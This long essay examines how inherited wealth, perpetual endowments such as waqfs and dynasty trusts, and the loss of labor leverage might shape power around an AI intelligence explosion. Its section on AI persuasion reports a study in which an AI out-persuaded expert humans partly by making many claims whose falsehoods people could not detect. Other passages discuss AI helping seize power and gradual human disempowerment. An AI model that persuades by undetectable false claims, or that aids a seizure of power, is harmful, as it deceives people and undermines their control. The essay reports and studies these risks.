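On 26 January 2026, the research organization Forethought published *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI speeds up technological development as dramatically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, perhaps within months or years. Under his proposal, a panel of experts would use AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data to decide when the explosion had begun. The United States would commit in advance to pausing development of the most advanced AI for one month at that point and to holding a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models.

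The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, space resources, the rights of digital beings, and ways to preserve democracy and people's economic power once human labor is obsolete. The convention would therefore cover what owners of pre-transition wealth can buy with it and whether everyone else gets a share.

In the note, MacAskill compares his convention with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he says the United States wrote almost entirely. The comparison with the 1787 Constitutional Convention came up in a February interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people founding a country may agree on a procedure more easily than on the laws themselves, and MacAskill called this a great analogy. He remembered about 40 people debating for three months and agreeing on procedures that left room for experiment,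 but he did not discuss who they were or what they owned.

MacAskill expects the United States to be "calling the shots", with China and some European countries as the other important participants. The note gives no seats to companies, investors or the public. But the president would presumably choose the American delegates, and might well choose people from the industry, whose leaders he had already invited to sign the White House accord of September 2026. The choice of experts to declare the threshold would also matter, because a company that feared the pause would want experts who were slow to declare it, while a company that was behind might want experts who were quick to.

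Wealthy people could influence MacAskill's proposed convention most easily by funding the first draft, because its delegates would have only one month, while the Philadelphia delegates had almost four. MacAskill sees it as an advantage of his plan that think tanks would start work early, and he notes that much of the drafting of a new country's constitution often takes place well before its convention. He also hopes the delegates will use AI to help them deliberate. The developers of that AI would then have some influence over the wording, as Morris did, and a biased summary is harder to notice than a change in punctuation.

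In the United States a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block one. The wealthy would be divided over a treaty on space resources, because its failure would help whoever can reach the resources first but hurt owners who need a recognized title before they can borrow or sell.

MacAskill admits that the plan might fail because the leading country has little reason to pause, the agreement may have no force afterwards, and a month could be too long if rivals are close behind. He expects the lead to be longer than a month, and thinks the pause would reduce the danger of theft or attack by other countries. He also calls the note work in progress and says he doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research. A commenter adds that governments might wait for an intelligence explosion that never comes and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

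*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay in the magazine Noema, suggests that company heads could also host a worldwide deliberation in which AI models would turn people's views into a global constitution for AI, and that they may be better placed to do so than elected leaders. The essay concedes that such a document would have limited legitimacy, but points out that the constitutional traditions we now respect began with exclusions at least as serious. However, data on how long constitutions last suggest that exclusion shortens their lives.

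Some AI companies already have something like a constitution in the documents that tell their models how to behave. In the interview, MacAskill said that a few people, even within the leading companies, decide what these documents say. If governments were to build advanced AI themselves, he would rather several countries wrote its instructions together than the United States alone, because each would want to rule out an AI that helped any one head of state seize power. He is unsure whether such a project would be better than leaving development to private companies. A small group writes the companies' documents, as at a constitutional convention, but there is no ratification vote and the company can rewrite them whenever it likes. Influence over them is therefore easy to gain but insecure, unless AI systems one day enforce the documents against the companies that wrote them.

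MacAskill prefers to postpone the biggest decisions. He uses "lock-out" for a rule that deliberately keeps a question open, such as a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. The ban would stop the very rich from claiming those systems early, but it would not stop their fortunes from growing in the meantime. Someone who held 0.1 percent of world wealth, and whose fortune grew at 20 percent a year while everyone else's grew at 15, would own about 2.3 percent by 2100 and so enter the postponed negotiation with more than twenty times their original share.

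## Perpetual endowments, waqfs and dynasty trusts

An owner who has no part in writing a constitution can still set rules for their own property and try to make them permanent. Controlling property after death through such rules is called dead-hand control. Trammell and Patel expect more demand for it once heirs can't fall back on wages.

In the usual arrangement, a founder gives up ownership of an asset, such as farmland or shares, and names a purpose for its income. Trustees hold the asset and have a legal duty to use it only for that purpose. If they don't, a beneficiary or an official can ask a court to enforce the founder's terms. Heirs cannot sell the asset because they don't own it. But the founder depends on trustees and judges who may not have been born yet, unless AI can one day do their jobs.

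### The waqf

The economist Timur Kuran (2001) describes one of the largest such systems in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*. A waqf is a trust under Islamic law in which a man or woman permanently sets aside property, originally land or buildings, to pay for a service. Jurists developed its legal form from about 755. The manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly, and a local judge supervised.

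Kuran thinks the waqf began as an implicit bargain between property owners and rulers. Rulers often confiscated private wealth, but seizing a waqf made them look impious, so property was safer in a waqf. In return, society expected the founder to provide something useful. Of the Ottoman waqfs registered in the eighteenth century, 18 percent were purely charitable, 75 percent supported the founder's family and also spent significant sums on others, and only 7 percent served nobody outside the family. Officials had little reason to object to the lost taxes, because they and the rest of the ruling class founded 80 to 90 percent of Turkish waqfs in that century.

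Around 1800, about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue. When Turkey became a republic in 1923, waqfs held three-quarters of its arable land. In 1552, Hürrem, the wife of Sultan Suleiman the Magnificent, endowed a waqf in Jerusalem with 26 villages, a covered bazaar and 11 flour mills, whose income funded a soup kitchen for centuries.

Some founders wanted to influence what people thought. Those who endowed schools often required teachers to be loyal to them and resist subversive ideas. Mosque founders could prescribe prayers, and half a century after Turkey abolished its monarchy, congregations at certain mosques in Anatolia were still praying for the health of the reigning sultan.

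Waqfs were rigid. If a founder had said that a farm must grow cabbages, the manager could not plant apple trees. Ottoman founders typically let the manager make certain changes, but usually only once. In 1789, some of the staff of Hürrem's waqf wanted a money changer to cope with rising turnover, and the manager refused because Hürrem had not provided for one when she set up the waqf in 1552.

Kuran (2014), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, argues that waqfs helped sustain authoritarian rule, even though they held enough land that they might have checked rulers. The founder had fixed what a waqf could do, so it could not join a lasting political coalition, and its beneficiaries had no say over its managers. In Western Europe, by contrast, towns, guilds and universities became corporations that could rewrite their own rules, and some grew strong enough to resist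 kings.

It is hard to know how much of the region's authoritarianism to attribute to waqfs. In his later book *Freedoms Delayed*, Kuran also blames rules against leaving Islam. A review on ggd.world notes that he rejects the Mongol conquests as an explanation because the Mongols never reached North Africa, which is also illiberal. That weakens one rival theory but doesn't show how large the effect of waqfs was.

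Evidence from Indonesia suggests that waqfs can have political effects. According to Broadstreet's *Religion and Political Economy in History (Part III)*, places with more waqf investment in the 1960s later had more support for Islamist parties and adopted more local sharia laws. The resulting influence went mainly to the local religious leaders who ran schools supported by the waqfs, rather than to the donors.

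### Mortmain and the rule against perpetuities

English kings disliked perpetual ownership because it cost them money. A feudal lord collected a payment when a tenant died, and took the income from the land if the heir was a child. A monastery did not die or have heirs, so the lord lost this revenue when a monastery acquired the land. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 banned transfers of land to religious bodies, though the Crown later sold licenses that allowed them. In 1736 Parliament, worried about disinherited families, voided gifts of land to charity made in the last year of the owner's life. Versions of that law lasted until 1960.

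Families also wanted to tie up land forever, and judges stopped them with the rule against perpetuities. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, explain that the rule lets an owner control property for the lifetime of anyone the owner might have known, plus 21 years for the next generation to grow up. Suppose a woman leaves a farm in trust for her descendants, and her youngest living relative is a newborn granddaughter who lives to 85. Everyone's right to the farm must be settled within about 106 years. A gift to "the first of my descendants to become a judge" would traditionally fail at once, because that might not happen for 300 years.

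The rule against perpetuities kept land on the market and limited the damage from instructions that no longer made sense. It did not apply to charitable trusts in the same way, so a founder could endow a school forever but not a family.

### American dynasty trusts

A change in federal tax law in 1986 led many American states to abandon the rule against perpetuities. Congress began taxing wealth that skipped a generation, but it let each person exempt a limited sum. In 2005 the limit was $1 million for gifts during life or $1.5 million at death, and it is now $15 million. If the exempt money goes into a trust, later generations can benefit from it without paying estate or gift tax for as long as state law allows the trust to last, which is forever in a state without the rule.

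By the end of 2004, twenty states had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts, and Sitkoff's *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* later put the number at nearly half of the states. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used banks' reports to federal authorities to compare states that had abolished the rule with those that had not. They found that abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 percent. Across the 17 states in the data that had abolished the rule, this comes to roughly $100 billion, a tenth of all trust assets reported in 2003. That total is a point estimate, and it excludes assets held by family members and other trustees who do not report to a bank regulator.

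The money went only to states that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. This suggests donors cared more about tax than about governing distant descendants. In a companion study of the years before 1986, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found that abolishing the rule against perpetuities had not brought states extra trust business. In a typical family, the first to benefit from abolition are the donor's great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6 percent of the donor's genes.

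A $15 million trust that grew 4 percent a year after inflation, paid nothing out and owed no estate tax would hold about $1.7 billion after 120 years. If the family instead paid a 40 percent estate tax every 30 years, it would have about $215 million. Such a trust protects a family's share of wealth well, but it usually does little to advance the founder's opinions, because most family trusts only tell the trustees to support relatives. The exception is a trust that holds voting shares in a company, because its trustees can influence what the company does.

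### Seizure, drift and revision

Governments have ended many endowments that were meant to be perpetual. Henry VIII closed roughly 800 English monasteries and other religious houses between 1536 and 1540 and took their property. The government of his son, Edward VI, then dissolved the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for their founders' souls, on the ground that such prayers were superstition. Some of the proceeds went to grammar schools that bear Edward's name. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) describes how French school endowments that donors had intended to be perpetual vanished within a few years.

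Whether a seizure of endowed land lasts depends partly on who ends up with the land. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs in the 1470s, and his son gave them back after strong resistance. Henry VIII's officials sold much of the monasteries' land to gentlemen and merchants, so when his daughter Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let the buyers keep the land.

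Waqfs lost their protection gradually. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six Egyptian rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges mostly stopped them. By the nineteenth century, many people saw waqfs as a way for families and managers to enrich themselves, and governments met much less resistance to seizing them. Egypt nationalized waqf land in 1812, though people soon founded huge new waqfs. In 1839 the Ottoman government put the empire's waqfs under a ministry, which later spent their income on palaces, parades and foreign debt. The Turkish republic replaced the ministry with a state directorate in 1924, and Egypt abolished family waqfs after its 1952 revolution.

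Kuran shows that trustees had prepared the way for this. In fourteenth-century Shiraz, corrupt managers controlled nearly all the property of the city's 500 waqfs. Elsewhere, tenants renewed their leases until their children could claim ownership of the land. Hürrem had intended her soup kitchen for the poor, the weak and the devout, and nearly any Muslim near Jerusalem could count as devout. By the eighteenth century, some of the richest families drew income from it, and an Ottoman governor had put himself on the payroll. The government in Istanbul repeatedly tried to cut the list of recipients, but each time the managers went back to adding members of the upper classes.

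Courts can also change a founder's terms openly. When a charitable gift's purpose has become impossible or unlawful, the doctrine of cy pres (from the French for "as near as possible") may allow a judge to redirect the gift to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn the public against slavery. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, a Massachusetts court used the money to educate freed slaves. But the court struck down a second gift in Jackson's will, for women's rights, because its purpose was to change the law and the court did not consider that charitable. A founder who wants perpetual political influence therefore can't always count on a court to enforce the terms of a gift.

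Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant, left a fortune in 1831 for a boarding school for poor white orphan boys, and forbade clergymen to enter it. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the city officials who ran Girard College could not exclude Black boys. A local court then replaced the officials with private trustees, who could continue to exclude them. The school admitted its first Black students in 1968, after a federal court ruled against this arrangement, and its first girls in 1984. Courts ended the racial restriction on constitutional grounds, without needing cy pres, but only after more than a decade of lawsuits and protests. In 2013 the trustees asked to close the boarding program and high school to save money. A judge refused the next year because boarding was central to what Girard had wanted.

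### Franklin's 200-year experiment

In June 1789 Benjamin Franklin added a clause to his will that left £1,000, then about $4,444, to each of Boston and Philadelphia. For 200 years the cities were to lend the money to young married tradesmen at 5 percent interest. Franklin took the idea from a parody of him that a French mathematician published in 1785, in which a character leaves a small sum to grow for 500 years, according to DeLeon (1993). Franklin thanked the mathematician for the idea.

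Franklin calculated correctly that £1,000 at 5 percent would grow to about £131,000 in a century. Each city was to spend £100,000 of that on public works and lend out the rest, which would grow to £4,061,000 after another hundred years, according to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017). The projected total for the two cities was about $36 million. The actual total in 1991 was $6.5 million, according to the dissertation *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995).

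TIME's *Ben's Bad Calculation* notes that both funds suffered when borrowers defaulted in the mid-nineteenth century. Boston then put most of its money in what Bruce Yenawine, the historian who wrote the dissertation, called "a savings company for the rich". Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, though in the last 50 years mostly for home mortgages. Mental Floss puts the final sums at $4.5 million for Boston and $2 million for Philadelphia. Yenawine thought that Philadelphia, despite its smaller sum, had come closer to what Franklin wanted.

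Even Boston's fund grew more slowly than people tend to assume in such calculations. £1,000 in 1789 was worth roughly $100,000 in 2008, according to *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps On Giving*, or about $60,000 in 1990. If each city spent three-quarters of its fund halfway through, as Franklin instructed, Boston's money grew a little under 3 percent a year after inflation and Philadelphia's about 2.5 percent.

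Butterfield (1990) reported in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* that people were arguing over the money when Franklin's trust ended. Philadelphia's mayor had suggested a party with the singers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A judge decided instead to use the money to help high school graduates train for trades, crafts and applied sciences, which was close to Franklin's aim of helping tradesmen.

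### How many funds survive

Franklin's funds are famous partly because they lasted. At 4 percent real growth a year, $1 million becomes about $2.55 billion in 200 years (1.04^200 is about 2,550). If the fund also has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, its chance of surviving the 200 years is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent.

Suppose 100 founders each set aside $1 million on these terms. After 200 years, about 13 funds remain, with $2.55 billion each. Averaged over all 100 founders, including the 87 whose funds failed, the money has grown about 340-fold, or just under 3 percent a year. A historian who studied only the surviving funds would conclude that patient money grows 2,550-fold. If world wealth grew 3 percent a year, or about 370-fold, each surviving fund's share of it rose nearly sevenfold, but the founders' combined share fell slightly.

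| Yearly chance of destruction | Funds surviving 200 years | Average growth, counting failures | Founders' combined share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37% | 940-fold | 2.5 times the original |
| 1% | 13% | 340-fold | 0.9 times |
| 1.6% | 4% | 100-fold | 0.3 times |
| 2% | 2% | 45-fold | 0.1 times |

The 1.6 percent row is based on Ottoman cash waqfs. From the fourteenth century, founders increasingly endowed waqfs with cash, which the managers lent out. Only a fifth of these waqfs lasted more than a century, according to the economic historian Murat Çizakça, whom Kuran cites. A constant failure risk of 1.6 percent a year would produce that result. Çizakça blames most of the failures on founders having fixed the interest rate that managers could charge. In eighteenth-century Bursa, managers borrowed from their own waqfs at the fixed rate and lent the money to moneylenders in Istanbul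 and Ankara at a higher one. A modern endowment can change its investments, so its risk may be lower.

The example is optimistic in other ways. A fund that earns 4 percent and spends 4 percent on its purpose does not grow. If the trustees and their advisers take 1 percent of the assets each year, the fund grows about 340-fold instead of 2,550-fold, the same average loss that the 1 percent risk of destruction causes. The calculation also assumes that each fund's risk is independent, whereas Henry VIII and the French revolutionaries destroyed hundreds at once. To reduce that risk, a founder would have to spread the money across several countries.

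### Whether the dead should have a say

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, attacked perpetual foundations in the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He judged them only by their public usefulness. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* explains that he thought they kept capital out of productive investment and encouraged idleness by giving charity without requiring work. He also argued that founders cannot pass on their zeal to the people who carry out their plans, or foresee how society's needs will change. If every person who ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, the living would have to dig up the tombs to find land to farm.

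Thomas Jefferson went further in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, three months after Franklin finished his will. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and that a person's right to property ends at death, so the next owner holds it only because society's rules allow it. Using mortality tables, he estimated that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that laws, constitutions and public debts should expire after that long. Madison replied that some debts, such as those taken on to win independence, benefit later generations. He also thought property would lose much of its value whenever the laws that protected it were about to expire.

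In essays of 1833 and 1869, John Stuart Mill argued that the state should respect a founder's wishes for as long as the founder could reasonably foresee conditions. After that, it should be free to change the use of the money while staying fairly close to the original purpose. He opposed abolishing endowments because governments and markets both tend to supply what most people already want, while an endowment can keep an unpopular opinion or an unfashionable school alive until more people see its merits.

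The strongest argument for letting the dead keep control is that donors give more if they trust that others will respect their terms. In Kuran's account of the waqf, founders paid for soup kitchens and schools partly because the law promised to protect what they had set aside. The argument is weaker for permanent control, because American donors showed little interest in controlling property beyond a century until Congress attached a tax break to doing so. A time limit would probably discourage few of them.

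### The founder's aims and the founder's name

The institutions have often outlasted their founders' aims. Merton College, Oxford, which Walter de Merton founded in 1264 partly to educate his nephews, still teaches students under his name. Girard College still boards children from poor families, many of whom Girard would have turned away. Boston used its share of Franklin's money to help found a technical school that bears his name, and between 1960 and 1990 its fund lent to more than 7,000 medical students, though Franklin had intended the loans for struggling tradesmen.

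Where trustees kept to a founder's aims, it was usually because the people around them still agreed with those aims. Almost everyone in 1990 approved of helping young people learn a trade, so Franklin's money still did some of what he wanted. Few people with any power wanted to pay for prayers for the dead in 1547, or for a school that excluded Black children in 1968, and legal instructions did not protect either for long. Money helps most when later generations share a founder's goals but would not have paid for them. These cases include almost no successful attempts to make future generations value something they would otherwise reject, although the prayers for the sultan continued for fifty years after the last sultan's reign ended.

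## What happens to money's power when labor loses its leverage

Judges, trustees and voters have often refused to do what a rich person paid for. Part of their independence comes from labor leverage, the bargaining power people have because others need their work, taxes or military service. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would lose that leverage, and the same fortune might buy much more influence.

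### Why the rich shared power

Britain's Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, mostly to men poorer than its own members. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich agreed to a reform likely to cost them so much because they feared a revolution, and only the vote could convince the poor that concessions would last.

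In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years, when they happen to be well organized. The rich could pay them to stay calm in such a year, but the poor know the payments would stop once the danger passed. Suppose a poor household has $10,000 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would bring it another $4,000. A revolution would leave it with $12,000 a year permanently, after accounting for the damage the revolution causes.

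Suppose the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, and the household discounts the future by 5 percent a year. If the rich pay it $4,000 only in those years, its income is worth as much to it as a steady $10,580 a year. The household would rather revolt, and the rich can prevent this only by extending the vote, which would bring it the $4,000 every year. If the poor could threaten revolution in six years out of ten, payments in those years would make its income worth a steady $12,480, and the rich could prevent a revolution without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

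Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. This fits the theory, though liberal ideas were also spreading between these countries. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three rival explanations: the elite's values changed, factions within it wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women.

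Another objection is that the rich could not have been conceding redistributive taxes if no government could collect them. According to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, later research found that states lacked the capacity to collect such taxes until after they had extended the vote. Rulers may have avoided building that capacity because they feared how others would use it. Rich countries can collect these taxes now, and automation would not by itself remove that ability.

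### How the rich can win anyway

After the American Civil War, enslaved people in the South gained freedom and the vote, yet large plantations with low-paid, uneducated workers survived until the middle of the twentieth century. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) attribute this to landowners replacing their lost de jure power with de facto power by disenfranchising Black citizens, obstructing workers who wanted to move, and using violence.

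In the 2008 model, an elite and the citizens compete for control in every period. The elite's power depends on what it spends on politics. The citizens' power depends on their own spending, on how well they happen to organize that period, and on a fixed bonus if the country is a democracy. Whichever group is stronger sets the economic rules and decides whether the country is a democracy in the next period.

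Members of the elite spend more because each has more at stake. Imagine a million workers who each produce $10,000 of goods a year, and a thousand landowners. If the landowners win, they hold down wages, which wastes a tenth of output, and they keep 40 percent of the rest. Each landowner gains $3.6 million a year, while each worker loses $4,600.

When democracy strengthens the citizens, the landowning elite responds by spending more. Under some conditions the extra spending fully offsets the effect of democracy, and the elite gets its preferred rules as often as under a dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy that keeps serving the elite "captured". A modest increase in the citizens' advantage can even make elite control more likely, because the landowners have more to fear from losing. But a large enough advantage can make democracy permanent.

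Automation would weaken the elite's motive for seeking political control in the 2008 model and strengthen it in the 2000 model. In the 2008 model, the elite wants control in order to hold down wages, and citizens do better when it has less to gain from doing so. Owners of a fully automated economy would gain nothing from lower wages. In the 2000 model, the rich and poor fight over taxes, and these owners would pay nearly all of them because they would receive nearly all the income. That model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back once the poor have it, so anyone who expects automation to undo democracy has to explain how elites would take back the vote or make it worthless.

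### The case that automation undoes democracy

For most of recorded history, states with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or fell under the influence of larger neighbors. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the standard form of government again. Industrialization may have helped democracy spread. Automation could make labor less valuable, which would give elites less reason to accept democracy. They would also have more reason to fear it, because people without work would demand more radical redistribution.

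*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the same reasoning to companies and governments in general. Laine also wrote the 2024 essay on capital after AGI, under the name L Rudolf L. Drago and Laine think states began to treat people better because liberal ideas spread, because countries could afford to, and because free, educated and prosperous citizens made a state stronger than its rivals. They think AI would make countries richer still and that its effect on ideas is hard to predict, but that it would remove the competitive advantage of having such citizens. Their best case is a society like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on a shared resource but people without much capital can't affect the wider world.

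*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) distinguishes the control that people exercise deliberately, by voting or boycotting, from the protection they get because institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suspect that this protection matters more than elections, though it is hard to notice because it has never been absent. Governments need people to pay taxes, to serve as police and soldiers, and to write and apply the law. AI could reduce all of these needs at once, without any single dramatic event.

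Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rich people could lose power along with everyone else. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge may lose to rivals that let faster AI systems decide, so owners would also be under pressure to hand decisions to AI. A founder might keep every voting share and still approve whatever the company's AI advisers proposed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critically points out that this kind of scenario assumes technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalled for some years, legislatures and unions would have time to respond. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an especially bleak version in which elites undo public education and see no reason to support a universal basic income, but he presents it as a tail risk rather than a forecast.

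### The example of oil states

Writers on both the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment compare the automated state to a rentier state, which gets more of its income from payments for a resource than from taxes. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross cites a stricter definition by the economist Hazem Beblawi, in which few people work to produce the resource, foreigners pay for it, and the money goes straight to the government.

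Michael Ross's 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. He considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of a say. They can afford stronger security forces. And growth from oil doesn't bring the education and new kinds of work that helped people organize elsewhere. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the study has almost 4,000 citations.

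The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. When they followed countries over long periods, they found no general tendency for reliance on oil to produce dictatorship. Menaldo later argued that the causation often runs the other way. According to the University of Washington's account of his book *The Institutions Curse*, weak governments give foreign companies generous terms, which lead to more discoveries. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil does seem to have hindered democracy from the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that foreign companies had kept.

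If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. AI companies are likely to collect most AI revenue at first, and a government that relied on taxing them would need to keep a few large taxpayers content. The influence that ordinary people lose might then go more to shareholders than to officials, which would be better for holders of pre-transition wealth than the oil analogy suggests.

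The timing also differs. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, as the United States was before it built AI. But oil states have never stopped needing workers and soldiers, so they show only what happens when a government needs less tax revenue. Foreign workers do most of the work in Qatar but have no vote and little freedom to organize. Being needed evidently isn't enough to give people political power, so labor leverage may explain less of democracy than these theories imply.

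### Influence without consent

Even a government that can ignore taxpayers needs people to carry out its orders. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after being ordered to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. Private donors have faced a milder form of the same constraint. They have needed advocates who partly agree with them, and Greg Brockman dropped a planned donation because OpenAI employees objected.

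AI systems could do much of the work of soldiers, lawyers and campaigners without needing to agree with its purpose. The Intelligence Curse notes that fewer people would have to go along with a military action, but it leaves open whether this would make coups easier, because software could also limit what an AI army can do. The change would be less dramatic for a private owner, who could run a think tank, a legal campaign and a million conversations with voters without persuading any employees that the cause was good.

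The owner would still need the cooperation of whoever supplies the AI. A developer can train its models to refuse certain requests or to argue for some positions and not others. An owner who once needed the consent of a thousand employees might need only one company's. That consent is easier to get if the company is friendly, but the owner has no substitute if every good supplier refuses.

### How well AI persuades

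The best evidence on AI as a paid advocate is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Some of the human persuaders were experts, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues themselves and received pay for research and bonuses for good results.

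| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when it had to keep its messages as short as a debater's and write them as slowly. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

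In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average and professional canvassers by about 7. The canvassers worked for a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation effect had disappeared after four and a half months. The participants were paid to give a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour, which few voters would do unpaid, and the experiments did not measure votes.

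If the effect of one conversation fades, a campaign has to keep talking to people, which favors whoever can pay for it. The study paid its canvassers £140 an hour. At four conversations an hour, each conversation costs £35, so talking to a million people once would cost £35 million. The paper gives no cost per conversation for the AI, but the AI's operators could repeat the campaign every month without recruiting or training more staff. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people eventually stop listening.

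AI persuasion could concentrate power in two ways. Governments, companies and campaigns that already have the most resources could get the best systems, or everyone could have access but the companies that build the systems could decide which arguments the systems will make. But if persuasion becomes cheap enough, small charities and activists could compete with better-funded rivals. The effect of money would then depend on how much better an expensive system is than a cheap one.

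### A formula for the contest

Economists often describe a fight over influence as a contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Let M stand for money's political strength and P for popular leverage, which includes strikes, votes, taxes and refusals to obey. Then

money's influence = M / (M + P)

If the political influence of money (M) is 1 and popular leverage (P) is 4, the rich get their way 20 percent of the time. If P falls to 0.25 while M stays at 1, they get their way 80 percent of the time, although nobody has become richer. Only the ratio of M to P matters, so halving popular leverage helps the rich as much as doubling their political spending would. If AI also made each dollar four times as effective, M would rise to 4.

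| | Popular leverage of 4 | Popular leverage of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Money as effective as now | 20% | 80% |
| Money four times as effective | 50% | 94% |

These numbers are illustrative, and they describe the rich as a group. Someone who supplies 1 percent of the political money has 0.2 percent of the influence in the first case and 0.8 percent when popular leverage falls to 0.25. Even if popular leverage vanished, this person would have at most 1 percent, because other owners would supply the remaining 99 percent of the money and might want different things.

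The drop from 4 to 0.25 also depends on votes and legal rights losing most of their force. Suppose 3 of the original 4 units of popular leverage come from people's work and 1 from their votes and legal rights. If automation destroys only the 3 units from work, money's influence rises from 20 percent to 50 percent. It reaches 80 percent only if votes and legal rights also lose three-quarters of their force.

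The formula's biggest omission is the state. Officials enforce property rights, run elections and command the army, so they can reduce M by confiscating wealth or reduce P by canceling a vote. In 1867 the British government needed rich people to pay taxes and workers to stay at work. A government with its own AI systems, factories and soldiers might need neither group, and it could then ignore both, whatever the values of M and P.

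### What might keep ordinary people powerful

People who lose their jobs can still vote, and democratic institutions may be sturdier than pessimists think. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that writers on the far future underestimate the institutional dynamics that carried liberal societies past earlier predictions of crisis. But states still needed their people during every earlier crisis, so those recoveries cannot show what would happen if states no longer needed them.

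Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments treat them generously. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to the old, the disabled and the destitute. The rich also help enforce the tax system on one another, because their taxes pay for the courts that punish tax cheats. Trammell and Ho conclude that such support could continue indefinitely.

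Most voters today work, have retired parents, and expect to retire themselves. This is part of why they support pensions for people who no longer have labor leverage. After full automation, a small group of owners would be paying for nearly everyone else, and would have no similar reason to expect to need the payments. Pensions show that a majority with leverage will support a minority without it, but it would be much harder to get a small group of owners to support everyone else.

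Taxing capital might become easier because there would be more of it to tax. A 20 percent tax on capital income raises less than 7 percent of national income when capital earns a third of that income, and 20 percent when capital earns all of it. Data centers are also hard to hide and slow to move. Carvalho is less hopeful, because AI companies could shift their profits on paper to low-tax countries, and governments might cut rates to attract them. He also expects companies that pay most of the taxes to gain a say in how governments spend the money. A sovereign wealth fund, which holds shares on the public's behalf, would receive dividends wherever a company moved, as Trammell and Ho note. But it would have to acquire the shares while voters still had the power to insist on it.

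People who can no longer stop production by striking might still be able to stop it by blocking roads or damaging power lines. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model, the poor threaten the rich because they can seize the capital, and they gain more from seizing it when the rich own more. Automation would therefore make revolution more rewarding, but AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might make it less likely to succeed. Those weapons could also reduce the damage that a strike or riot can do, which is why Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose protest as a last resort.

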